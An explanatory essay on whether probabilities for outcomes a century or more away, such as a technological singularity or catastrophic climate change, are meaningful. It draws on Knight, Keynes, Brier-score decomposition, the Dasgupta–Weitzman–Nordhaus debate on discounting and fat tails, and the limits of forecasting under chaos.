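# Can probabilities for a technological singularity and other outcomes more than a century away mean anything?

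## What a probability about the distant future claims, and how it could be meaningful

People who write about the long-term future often put probabilities on events a century or more away, such as human extinction, a certain level of world income in 2200, or the arrival of machines far more intelligent than humans. These numbers appear in cost-benefit analyses, surveys of experts and arguments about which dangers deserve attention first. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether they are informative. The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote in 2008 that nobody should believe a model of risk at horizons of 100 to 200 years, because nobody knows the probabilities. Others answer that anyone who acts with the far future in mind already relies on a guess about it, and that it is better to write the guess down.

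Suppose someone says there is a 30% chance of a technological singularity by 2150. A technological singularity is, roughly, a period in which machine intelligence improves itself, or drives technology, fast enough to transform human life. The 30% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers often explain a credence by a bet. A speaker with a credence of 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the singularity comes by 2150 and nothing if it does not. The horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it is about, is 124 years, so neither the buyer nor the seller of the ticket is likely to be alive in 2150.

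A listener therefore learns something about the speaker from the number alone. Whether the listener also learns about machines depends on how the speaker arrived at the number, and economists have argued about that for a century.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People facing a risk know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. Under uncertainty, they usually cannot form such a group because the situation is too unlike any other.

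Knight distinguished probabilities by where they come from. The one in six chance for each face of a fair die can be calculated, since nothing relevant distinguishes one throw from the next. A fire insurer cannot calculate the chance that a building will burn, but can count how often buildings of that class have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, and relies on what Knight called an estimate. He added that the differences are matters of degree. No two buildings are quite alike, and with a loose enough idea of similarity one could even count successful factory extensions. The probability of a singularity is far towards the estimate end of this range. One could group a singularity with the industrial revolution, with the evolution of human beings or with earlier technologies that enthusiasts announced too soon, and the probability would depend mostly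 on which group one chose.

Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave examples of increasing uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather is moderately so. He then listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in the social system of 1970, and wrote that on these matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability ...".

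The examples on that list all seem to depend on political choices, inventions and shifts of opinion, for which nobody has stable frequencies. Distance in time does not explain the list, since war in Europe was two and a half years away when the article appeared and 1970 was only 33 years off. A longer horizon leaves room for more such choices, inventions and shifts, which is one reason to worry about forecasts for 2150, but on Keynes's view a forecast can lack a calculable probability at two years as well as at a hundred.

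Both economists accepted that people form and use numbers anyway. Keynes thought that the need to act forces people to behave as if they had proper probabilities. He said they do this by treating the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, assuming that current prices and opinions sum up the prospects correctly, and copying the majority. He expected judgements based on these habits to change suddenly and violently. Knight's view was closer to that of people who defend long-range probabilities. He wrote that when only a single case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person expresses an opinion as "a successes in b trials" and acts on it like any other probability. So a critic who objects that a singularity has no known frequency is right, but this does not by itself show that a credence of 0.3 is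 meaningless.

Later writers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities and perhaps even the list of possible outcomes. In *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, the economist Lars Peter Hansen (2026) makes a finer distinction between risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Risk is not knowing the outcome when the probabilities are known. Ambiguity is not knowing which of several probability models is best. Misspecification is not knowing how a model might give flawed probabilities. Someone unsure whether to extrapolate from computer hardware or from the slow progress of brain science faces ambiguity. If both extrapolations omit whatever will decide the outcome, the problem is misspecification, and averaging them will not fix it.

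### What the word "singularity" refers to

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

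The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was mainly responsible for popularizing the word "singularity" for such ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) identified the decisive change as the use of technology to create greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also described the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world must be thrown away, which is a claim about prediction as well as machines.

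In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished loose, strict and core uses of the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, which he adopted, it means an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not either becomes infinite. He also defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

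Some quite ordinary scenarios meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose that by 2150 drugs and implants have made some people cleverer than anyone alive today, while machines lag behind. This is one of the routes Vinge lists, but it doesn't involve an ultraintelligent machine. Or suppose that a machine outthinks every human by 2060, but each later improvement takes more effort than the last and progress flattens. Good's machine would exist without the explosion he expected from it, and there would be no singularity in Chalmers's core sense. It is unclear whether this would be a singularity in Vinge's sense, because his essay identifies the event with the creation of superhuman intelligence but elsewhere calls the runaway its essence. A century of bewildering change without a superhuman mind would be a singularity only in the loose sense.

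Definitions of a singularity differ as much in the speed they require as in the kind of mind. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes any such hypothesis to specify a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the growth will end in a break in human history. He calculates that a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and less than eighteen months in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who accepts the 2% path and requires a thousandfold rise should therefore give the singularity no chance by 2150, however confident they are about the direction of change.

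Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. That figure is for "AI", the lowest of his grades, and is not his probability for a singularity. His argument for AI++ also carries the condition "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or active prevention. If a person gives a singularity by 2150 a 40% chance absent defeaters, and gives defeaters a 25% chance of stopping it, the unconditional credence is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. Two people could therefore report 40% and 30% without disagreeing, if the first figure assumes no defeaters and the second allows for them.

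### At a date, by a date, or ever

Some forecasts concern the state of the world at a date, such as world income in 2200 or, in Keynes's example, the price of copper in twenty years. The probability can go up or down as the date changes, because what is true at one date may be false later. For example, machines might run every laboratory in 2120 and be in ruins by 2150.

The probability that an event happens by a given date can only rise or stay the same as the date moves later. Good made a forecast of this kind when he wrote, in a passage Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but this is fairly weak evidence against his judgment, because "more probable than not" allows for a good chance of being wrong.

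Some claims are only about whether an event will ever happen. Vinge's remark that if the singularity can happen, it will, has no date in it, and neither does the first version of Chalmers's argument, which concludes that there will be AI++. Chalmers then added a timeframe of centuries. Without a timeframe, such a claim would be confirmed if the event happened, but no amount of waiting could refute it.

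People can agree on one of these questions and disagree widely on another, so a survey that asks only about 2150 can miss their disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Sam both say 30% by 2150. Ruth uses a constant hazard rate, the probability per year that the event happens given that it has not happened yet. To reach 30% in 124 years she needs a rate of about 0.29% a year, which commits her to about 39% by 2200 and, if the rate never falls, to near-certainty in the very long run. Sam thinks a singularity either is impossible or will come within four or five generations, so he says 30% by 2150, 30% by 2200 and 30% ever.

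Some events, such as human extinction, would leave no one to check the forecast. Rowe and Beard (2018) make this point in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, and also note that human extinction has no past instances to count.

### Five senses of "meaningful"

Even when the event and the date are fixed, "30%" could be meaningful in several senses. The number might be coherent with the speaker's other beliefs. It might come from someone whose forecasts are calibrated, or whose forecasts have resolution, meaning they distinguish events that happen from those that do not. It might be resilient, so that modest new evidence or another reasonable method would barely change it. Or it might be useful for a decision.

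Coherence is the easiest to get. It requires a person's credences to obey the rules of probability, so someone who says 30% by 2150 cannot say 25% by 2200. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* splits the singularity into three steps, each of which requires the one before: human-level machines within 100 years, rapid self-improvement by those machines, and a transformed world. The probability of the singularity is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given the one before. Someone who gives these 80%, 50% and 50% is incoherent if they give the singularity 30% instead of 20%. Coherence does not determine which of the four numbers they should change, and it gives no reason to prefer a coherent estimate of 30% to a coherent estimate of 2%.

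Calibration measures how well probabilities match what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated, or "reliable" in meteorology, if rain falls on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. Only a collection of forecasts can have this property. Knight saw that even when every event is unique, we can group one person's judgements and see how often that person turns out to be right. A meteorologist builds up such a record in a season, but someone forecasting events in 2150 will never have one for those forecasts. At best, they can point to their record on shorter-term questions and hope that the skill carries over.

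Even a perfect record of calibration may be worth little. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) repeats a warning long familiar to meteorologists, that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if nobody requires them to contain information. The standard way to make this exact begins with Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score takes the difference between each forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, squares it, and averages over all N forecasts:

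Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (y − p)²

Zero is perfect, and higher is worse. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score breaks into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with sorting the forecasts into groups that received the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability given to a group and the frequency with which events in that group happened. Despite its name, it measures error, so a calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty, in this formula only, is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only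 on the events.

Three forecasters give probabilities for 100 events, of which 10 happen. Ada says 10% every time. Ben says 2% for fifty of them, of which 1 happens, and 18% for the other fifty, of which 9 happen. Carla sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but says 0% for the low group and 50% for the high one.

| Forecaster | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
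|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.090 | 0.0836 |
| Carla | 0.0514 | 0.0064 | 0.090 | 0.135 |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben adds information. Ada repeats the base rate, as Brier advised forecasters with no skill to do. Carla knows as much as Ben but scores worse than Ada. Her fault is easier to correct than Ada's because statistical adjustment can improve the reliability of forecasts afterwards but not their resolution, as Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to verifying weather forecasts. Changing Carla's 0% and 50% to 2% and 18% would make her forecasts the same as Ben's. Ada gives every event 10%, so no adjustment to her forecasts can show which events are more likely.

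But the whole calculation, including the correction, needs a record of outcomes, and the singularity will provide only one. If it comes by 2150, the forecaster who said 30% scores 0.49 and a rival who said 3% scores 0.94. If it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.0009. Which of them scores better will hardly show who understood the matter.

Resilience, by contrast, can be checked now. Knight observed that a businessman makes an estimate and also judges how far to trust it, and that his actions depend as much on the trust as on the estimate. In an example adapted from Knight, two men each give a 50% probability of drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls. One has counted the balls and found equal numbers, while the other knows only that there are balls of both colours. Then someone draws a red ball, puts it back and mixes the urn. The man who counted stays at 50%. The other, if he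 began by treating every proportion of red as equally likely, should move to about 67%, and after five reds in a row to about 86%. A speaker can similarly test the 30% for a singularity by recalculating it from other reasonable starting points. If the answers run from 3% to 60%, the 30% depends heavily on which starting point the speaker happened to choose.

Such a number may still be useful. Rowe and Beard point out that the accuracy a probability of catastrophe needs depends on its use. Weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution requires a fairly accurate figure. Ranking dangers requires only their order, and getting several groups to work together may require only a bound that they all accept. One estimate they cite puts the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. That range is too wide for an insurer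 to set a premium. Rowe and Beard think its width is no reason to dismiss the danger, because the high upper end is a reason for attention. However, the range also contains values low enough to ignore, so they need a rule for acting on ranges.

The precision a decision needs depends on its threshold. If a research programme is worth its cost whenever the chance of a singularity by 2150 exceeds 1%, a speaker who wavers between 3% and 60% can support it without settling on a number. If another programme is worth its cost only above 25%, the same speaker's estimate of 30% gives almost no guidance, because the speaker's range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

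## Dasgupta's warning about models of risk over 100 to 200 years

Dasgupta (2008) gave his warning in *Discounting climate change*. In October 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues had published a review for the British government that called for strong and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Dasgupta put the cost of following Stern's advice at about 2% of the yearly output of rich countries. The economist William Nordhaus had long argued for controls that start gently and tighten over decades. By December, Nordhaus (2006) had objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that the case for sharp cuts depended decisively on the discount rate, which sets how much less weight a calculation gives to benefits for each year they lie in the future.

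Both sides used roughly the same formula for that rate:

discount rate on consumption ≈ δ + η × g

Here g is the forecast growth of consumption per person, δ is the rate at which the calculation discounts well-being only because it comes later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer, and if η is 2, a hundredth as much. Stern and Nordhaus both set η at 1. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance of human extinction, and Nordhaus set it at 3%. If g is 1.3% a year, Stern's discount rate is 1.4% and Nordhaus's is 4.3%. A loss of $1 million in a century is then worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $15,000 at Nordhaus's.

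Dasgupta agreed with Stern on δ but thought that both men set η too low. He found that under Stern's values, people in a very simple economy where wealth earns a safe 4% a year ought to save 97% of their income for much richer descendants. An η of 2 reduces that to about half, and an η of 3 to about a third. He suggested values between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher.

But the formula needs a forecast of growth. After adding modest risk to his model, Dasgupta considered what happens when the uncertainty is large. He wrote that "we shouldn't believe any model that explicitly models risk" once its horizon "extends 100–200 years into the future". He explained, "We simply don't know what the probabilities are." The pages that follow contain two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that nobody can learn the probabilities from the available record. The other is a proof that a planner who knew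 the probabilities exactly might still find that no policy is best.

### A finite past and an indefinite future

Suppose a forecaster treats each year's income growth as a random draw around a fixed average, and estimates that average from a hundred years of records. If growth typically varies by 3 percentage points from year to year, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.3 points. An error of that size hardly matters for next year's forecast. Over a century, good and bad years partly cancel, but the error in the average is repeated every year, so an estimate that is 0.3 points too high makes the forecast of income about 35% too high.

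In general, if σ is the yearly spread and the record covers m years, the variance of the forecast (in logarithms) h years ahead is

σ²h + σ²h²/m

The first term is the variance from luck, and the second is the variance from the mistake about the average. They are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. When the horizon is twice as long as the record, the second term is twice the first.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Learning, Structural Instability and Present Value Calculations*, applied this to share prices. In theory a share is worth the sum of all its expected future dividends, each discounted to today. Discounting reduces the logarithm of a distant dividend's value in proportion to the horizon, while uncertainty about average growth raises it in proportion to the square of the horizon. At long enough horizons the effect of uncertainty is larger, so the sum is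 infinite, even if the investor knows exactly how much growth varies from year to year. Pesaran and colleagues also found five breaks in the behaviour of American dividends between 1872 and 2003, three of them between 1911 and 1930. Data from before a break can mislead, so the useful record is often shorter than the full one.

The infinite share price comes from the small chance that growth is much faster than it has seemed. Dasgupta worried that it might instead be slower. The same arithmetic gives great weight to a small chance of very low growth when people mind losses enough, and he cited this work, along with papers by the economist Martin Weitzman, for the conclusion that very long runs of poor returns may not be especially unlikely. He added that there is almost no usable record from a world 3°C warmer than today's. This is a worse problem than a short record, because a forecaster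 can calculate how uncertain an average remains after a hundred years of data only by assuming that the next hundred years will follow the same process. With another century of observations from a cool planet, the calculated error would shrink, but forecasters would still know little about a hot one.

### A saving problem with no best answer

Dasgupta then assumed that the planner does know the probabilities. He used David Levhari and T. N. Srinivasan's 1969 model, in which society consumes part of its wealth each year and saves the rest. Wealth here includes skills, knowledge and nature as well as machines. The savings earn a return drawn afresh each year from the same distribution. The logarithm of one plus the return follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The normal distribution is thin-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme draws falls off very fast.

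The planner wants the highest expected total of well-being over an infinite future, discounted at δ. If r is the average return, the best share of wealth to keep each year is

s = (1+r)^(−(η−1)/η) × (1+δ)^(−1/η) × exp[(η−1)σ²/2]

When η is above 1, the last factor grows with σ, so a riskier future is a reason to save more. But a society that kept all its wealth every year would never consume anything, so an answer of 1 or more makes no sense. The formula gives such an answer when

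σ²/2 ≥ ln(1+δ)/[η(η−1)] + ln(1+r)/η

With η = 2, δ = 0.1% and r = 4%, the right-hand side is 0.0005 + 0.0196 = 0.0201, so the critical σ is the square root of 0.0402, or about 0.20. The table converts the share of wealth kept into the share of average income saved, on the same assumptions.

| Standard deviation of returns (σ) | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 0.10 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 77% |
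| 0.20 | 99.7% |
| 0.21 | 105%, which is impossible |

With η = 3, the critical value falls to about 0.163, although Dasgupta's article gives 0.17. The more weight the planner gives to bad outcomes, the less risk is needed to make the problem insoluble.

The reason is fairly easy to see when η = 2, because well-being is then −1 divided by consumption, which is always below zero but has no lower limit. If consumption falls to a hundredth of its present level, well-being is a hundred times as far below zero. Saving makes descendants richer on average, but the expected loss depends mainly on the unlucky paths. Suppose people save almost all their wealth. With σ at 0.20, each year's expected discounted loss is 0.9998 times the previous year's, so the sum over all future years is just finite. With σ at 0.21, the multiplier is 1.004, so the expected loss grows each year and the total is infinite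 however much people save. Dasgupta calls this result Proposition 4.

Proposition 4 is a problem for one way of using probabilities, the rule "maximise expected well-being". Someone might have an excellent credence for every possible level of world income in 2200 and still be unable to decide what to do by that rule. The proposition is no evidence that probabilities for the distant future are meaningless, since the planner in the model has perfect ones.

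A σ of 0.20 means that in about one year in six, humanity loses more than 16% of its wealth before anyone consumes anything. Nordhaus later collected figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found falls in output per person of at least 15% in only 11% of ten-year periods. Output is not the same as wealth, but 0.20 still looks much too high for the world's ordinary yearly shocks. Dasgupta arrived at a large σ by using it to represent what econometricians do not know about returns. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a mistake about the average return stays the same every year, whereas the model draws a new and independent shock each year. Proposition 4 shows what large known shocks would do, which is a different problem from not knowing how large the shocks are.

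### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, worked on that different problem. His model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. The logarithm of future consumption again follows a distribution such as the normal, but people now have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations.

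When the variable is normally distributed, taking this ignorance into account means replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution. The two are similar near the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. A normal variable falls more than five standard deviations below its mean about once in 3.5 million draws. For a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom, which is typical of a small sample, the equivalent is about once in 3,700. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount it stays "fat", meaning that the probability of a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value becomes more extreme.

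Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up today to provide one guaranteed unit in the future. The answer depends on the unit's value in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability and summed. This value rises exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. If that logarithm follows a normal distribution, the probability of very low consumption shrinks fast enough to keep the sum finite, but under a Student-t distribution it shrinks too slowly and the sum is infinite.

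Nobody would really give up everything for a slightly safer future, so Weitzman placed a floor under consumption and tied it to what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. His "dismal theorem" states that as the floor approaches zero, the amount people should give up grows without limit. If η is 2 and the value of civilisation per person is 100 times consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. If the value is 1,000 times consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. The calculation can therefore depend heavily on the value of civilisation, which hardly anyone would claim to know even to within a factor of ten.

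Faced with the same ignorance, Dasgupta told readers not to believe the model, while Weitzman kept it. He concluded that vague probabilities of disaster deserve more weight in the model, other things being equal, because vagueness fattens the tail of the distribution. He estimated that if governments strengthen climate policy only gradually, the chance of warming above 10°C in about two centuries is roughly 5%, and the chance of warming above 20°C is roughly 1%. He called these guesses "wildly uncertain".

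### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the theorem's mathematics but questioned its assumptions. The theorem holds only if well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the probability of a collision, even if it were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when prevention costs too much. He suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

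The theorem also requires a tail that is fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. In a simplified version, Nordhaus compared η with an exponent that measures how quickly falls in consumption become rarer as they get larger. By his condition, an exponent of 3 would require an η of at least 4. His figures for the 188 countries gave an exponent of about 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample, and he concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. But for falls of more than 70% his estimate was only 2.4, with a large error. That lowers the required η to about 3.4, which is within the range of 2 to 4 that Dasgupta had been willing to consider. The national figures may also understate the risk to the whole planet, which cannot trade with neighbours or receive aid from them as a country in a slump can.

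Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper bound on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide could cause, and suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. Finally, he pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. Asteroids too large for anyone to deflect, for example, would increase the expected loss but wouldn't affect what we should do.

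In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of these criticisms. He agreed that changing the measure of well-being or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but argued that this leaves a large finite number that depends on exactly where and how the analyst makes the cut. A limit on temperature does not settle the number, because economists must also guess how much harm a very hot world would do. Many damage formulas fit the small warming for which there is some evidence but disagree enormously at high temperatures. Weitzman also noted that Nordhaus's own climate model used the kind of well-being function that Nordhaus was now criticising.

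### How far the warning reaches

The philosopher Corey Dethier doubts that more evidence would settle the dispute. Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Nordhaus and Weitzman largely agree that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to count them. If Dethier is right, economists can't decide whether to include these outcomes just from the fact that their probabilities are unknown.

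Part of the question can be tested. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates how fat the tails are in three widely used models of climate and the economy, using their figures for the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The estimates support the theorem in only one of the models, at low discount rates. But such a test can detect only the tails that modellers have built in. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

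Dasgupta's sentence reads as something like a universal rule, which is too broad if taken literally. A physicist can calculate that an atom of caesium-137 has about a 90% chance of decaying within a century, because its decay rate is constant and well measured. The warning is more plausible for economies and societies, where the underlying process may change. Even there, Dasgupta asserts the figure of 100 to 200 years without deriving it. The forecast error caused by a misestimated average grows steadily with the horizon, and how soon it matters depends on the length of the record and the purpose of the forecast.

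Proposition 4 cannot supply the figure either, because its condition contains δ, η, r and σ but no date. The proposition also applies only to an infinite future. If the planner stops counting after a fixed number of years, a best policy always exists. With η = 2 and σ = 0.25, which is well above the critical value, people should consume about 0.54% of their wealth in the first year if the plan covers the next 100 years, and about 0.13% if it covers 200. Dasgupta considered a fixed horizon but objected that any final date would be arbitrary. Doubling the horizon in this example cuts present consumption by three quarters, which supports his objection.

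A lower limit on well-being would also remove the paradox. With δ at 0.1%, the discounted total could then never be worse than 1,001 times the worst possible year. Dasgupta acknowledged this option but said that economists had little experience with such measures. He was also dissatisfied with cutting off the worst returns, because nobody knows where to cut, and with assuming a risk of extinction that rises fast enough over time, because nobody knows how to model it sensibly. These are reasons to be uneasy about the fixes, but they do not show that well-being has no lower limit, which the proof requires.

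Dasgupta thought that someone could reasonably favour spending much more than Stern's 2% without waiting for better probabilities or having a formal model to justify it. His reasons were that carbon dioxide had already passed its highest level in 650,000 years, the climate might have unknown tipping points, some of the damage would be irreversible, and clean energy might prove harder to develop than people hoped. Anyone who favours this spending still has to judge that disaster is likely enough to be worth the expense, and Dasgupta offered no method for deciding how much more to spend.

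## How information is lost as the horizon lengthens

Dasgupta put the limit for believable models of risk at 100 to 200 years. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who weighs effects rationally would rely on a forecast reaching beyond "a few centuries at most". The philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes him in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a paper on whether people can predictably improve the distant future. No single limit can be right for every subject, because knowledge of the present goes out of date much faster in some subjects than in others.

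### Forgetting the present

Imagine a country that is always either a democracy or a dictatorship and has a 10% chance of switching each decade. It is a democracy today. The chance that it will be one in ten years is 90%. In twenty years it is 82%, because the country may stay a democracy throughout (81%) or switch twice (1%). After n decades the chance is

½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ

The forecast's margin above 50% shrinks by a fifth each decade. The chance is 55.4% after 100 years and 50.6% after 200 years. Someone who didn't know how the country is governed today would say 50% for both dates.

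These forecasts stay perfectly calibrated at any horizon, but their resolution falls as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a forecaster does this for many such countries, half of them democracies at the start. Knowing today's governments removes 64% of the uncertainty term in the Brier score at ten years, 1.2% at 100 years and about 0.01% at 200.

The rate of switching matters as much as the horizon. If the chance of switching were 1% a decade, the forecast would still be 91% after a century and 57% after a millennium. Tarsney calls a state persistent if the chance of leaving it in any given period is low, and points out that people who want to change the distant future need both the state they bring about and the one they prevent to be persistent. Some features of the world do seem to be persistent. The economists Müller, Stock and Watson used more than a century of data and found that some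 countries' incomes converge so slowly that a hundred years might not reveal any convergence.

A forecast can also be confident when the present state no longer affects it. Suppose that each decade a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 50% chance of becoming a democracy. A forecaster should then put the probability of democracy in 100 years at about 98%, whichever government the country has now. That forecast still depends on the two switching rates, so the forecaster needs some basis for estimating them.

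### Small errors in a growth rate

An error in estimating average growth eventually matters more than random variation from year to year, as the arithmetic behind Dasgupta's first argument implies. The table compares the two for a forecaster whose estimate of average growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, when growth also varies independently from year to year by three points.

| Horizon | Standard deviation of log income from yearly shocks | From the uncertain average |
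|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 years | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 200 years | 0.42 | 2.00 |

A standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm means income could easily be 2.7 times higher or lower than the central forecast. With a standard deviation of 2, the factor is 7.4. The shocks alone would give factors of only about 1.35 after a century and 1.5 after two centuries.

An uncertainty of one percentage point in annual growth is realistic. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus combined a survey of experts with a statistical study of past growth. Their median forecast for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. At 2.1%, people in 2100 would be about 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. Growth one standard deviation lower would make them 2.4 times as rich, and growth one standard deviation higher would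 make them 17 times as rich.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, calculated similar ranges for American output per person from data for 1947 to 2014. Their 90% range for average growth was 0.3% to 3.7% a year over the next ten years and 0.9% to 2.7% over the next 75. The range is narrower over 75 years because good and bad years have more time to offset each other. But small differences in growth also have more time to compound, so output per person at the top of the range is 1.4 times that at the bottom after ten years and almost four times after 75.

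Those ranges rely on a prior for how long spells of fast or slow growth tend to last. Müller and Watson also calculated more cautious ranges, designed to contain the outcome at least 90% of the time for every degree of persistence in a broad family of models. At ten years the two kinds of range are the same. At 75 years the cautious one runs from −0.9% to 3.2% a year, so Americans in 2089 might be half as rich as in 2014 or more than ten times as rich. Both calculations use the same data, which contain too few long spells for a reliable estimate of how long such spells last.

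Agreement between forecasts this long is weak evidence that they are right. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, had published an 80% range for 75-year growth that almost matched the one Müller and Watson obtained from their prior, because two mistakes happened to cancel. The Office had treated its estimate of average growth as exact, which made its range too narrow, and had ignored signs that slow and fast periods tend to offset each other, which made the range too wide.

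Müller and colleagues found that pooling data across countries narrows the ranges somewhat, but they still describe the uncertainty over 100 years as very wide. Economists who estimate the harm from carbon dioxide need to look further ahead, roughly 300 years according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Over that period, an uncertainty of one percentage point in average annual growth becomes a factor of 20 in income.

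### Chaos and errors in the model

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simple set of equations in which tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones. If errors in a weather forecast double every five days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by five days, and measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends it by only about fifty.

In 1969 Lorenz reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that more detailed measurements cannot extend a weather forecast beyond a fixed limit. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that his 1969 paper dealt with how air movements of different sizes interact, which his 1963 equations do not describe. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the storms. Each improvement in the detail of the measurements therefore extends the forecast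 by less than the one before. If the first adds a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week, and so on, together they always add less than two weeks.

It may be possible to forecast the weather on a particular day more than two weeks ahead, which was long the accepted limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) produced forecasts for 2020 with skill beyond 30 days. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions with hindsight, which a working forecaster could not do.

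Even if weather could be forecast thirty days ahead, a forecaster could not tell whether it will rain in Toronto on a given day in 2126, but could be almost certain that January 2126 will be colder there than July. Chaos destroys the information that the starting point gives about later weather, much as in the example of the two governments, but leaves the long-run frequencies. If the forecaster's equations are right, the probabilities remain correct but gradually become less informative as the horizon lengthens.

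Small errors in the equations can do worse. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with an imaginary pond. A novice models the density of fish, r, as a fraction of the maximum the pond can hold, and calculates the next week's density as

4r(1 − r)

The true law is slightly different, but the novice's forecast for the next week is never wrong by more than 0.005. The novice also knows that his measurement of the fish is imprecise, so he calculates how 1,024 possible starting densities would develop. Frigg and colleagues did the same with the true law and compared the results. The two sets of probabilities overlapped well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the novice gave high probabilities to densities that would not occur.

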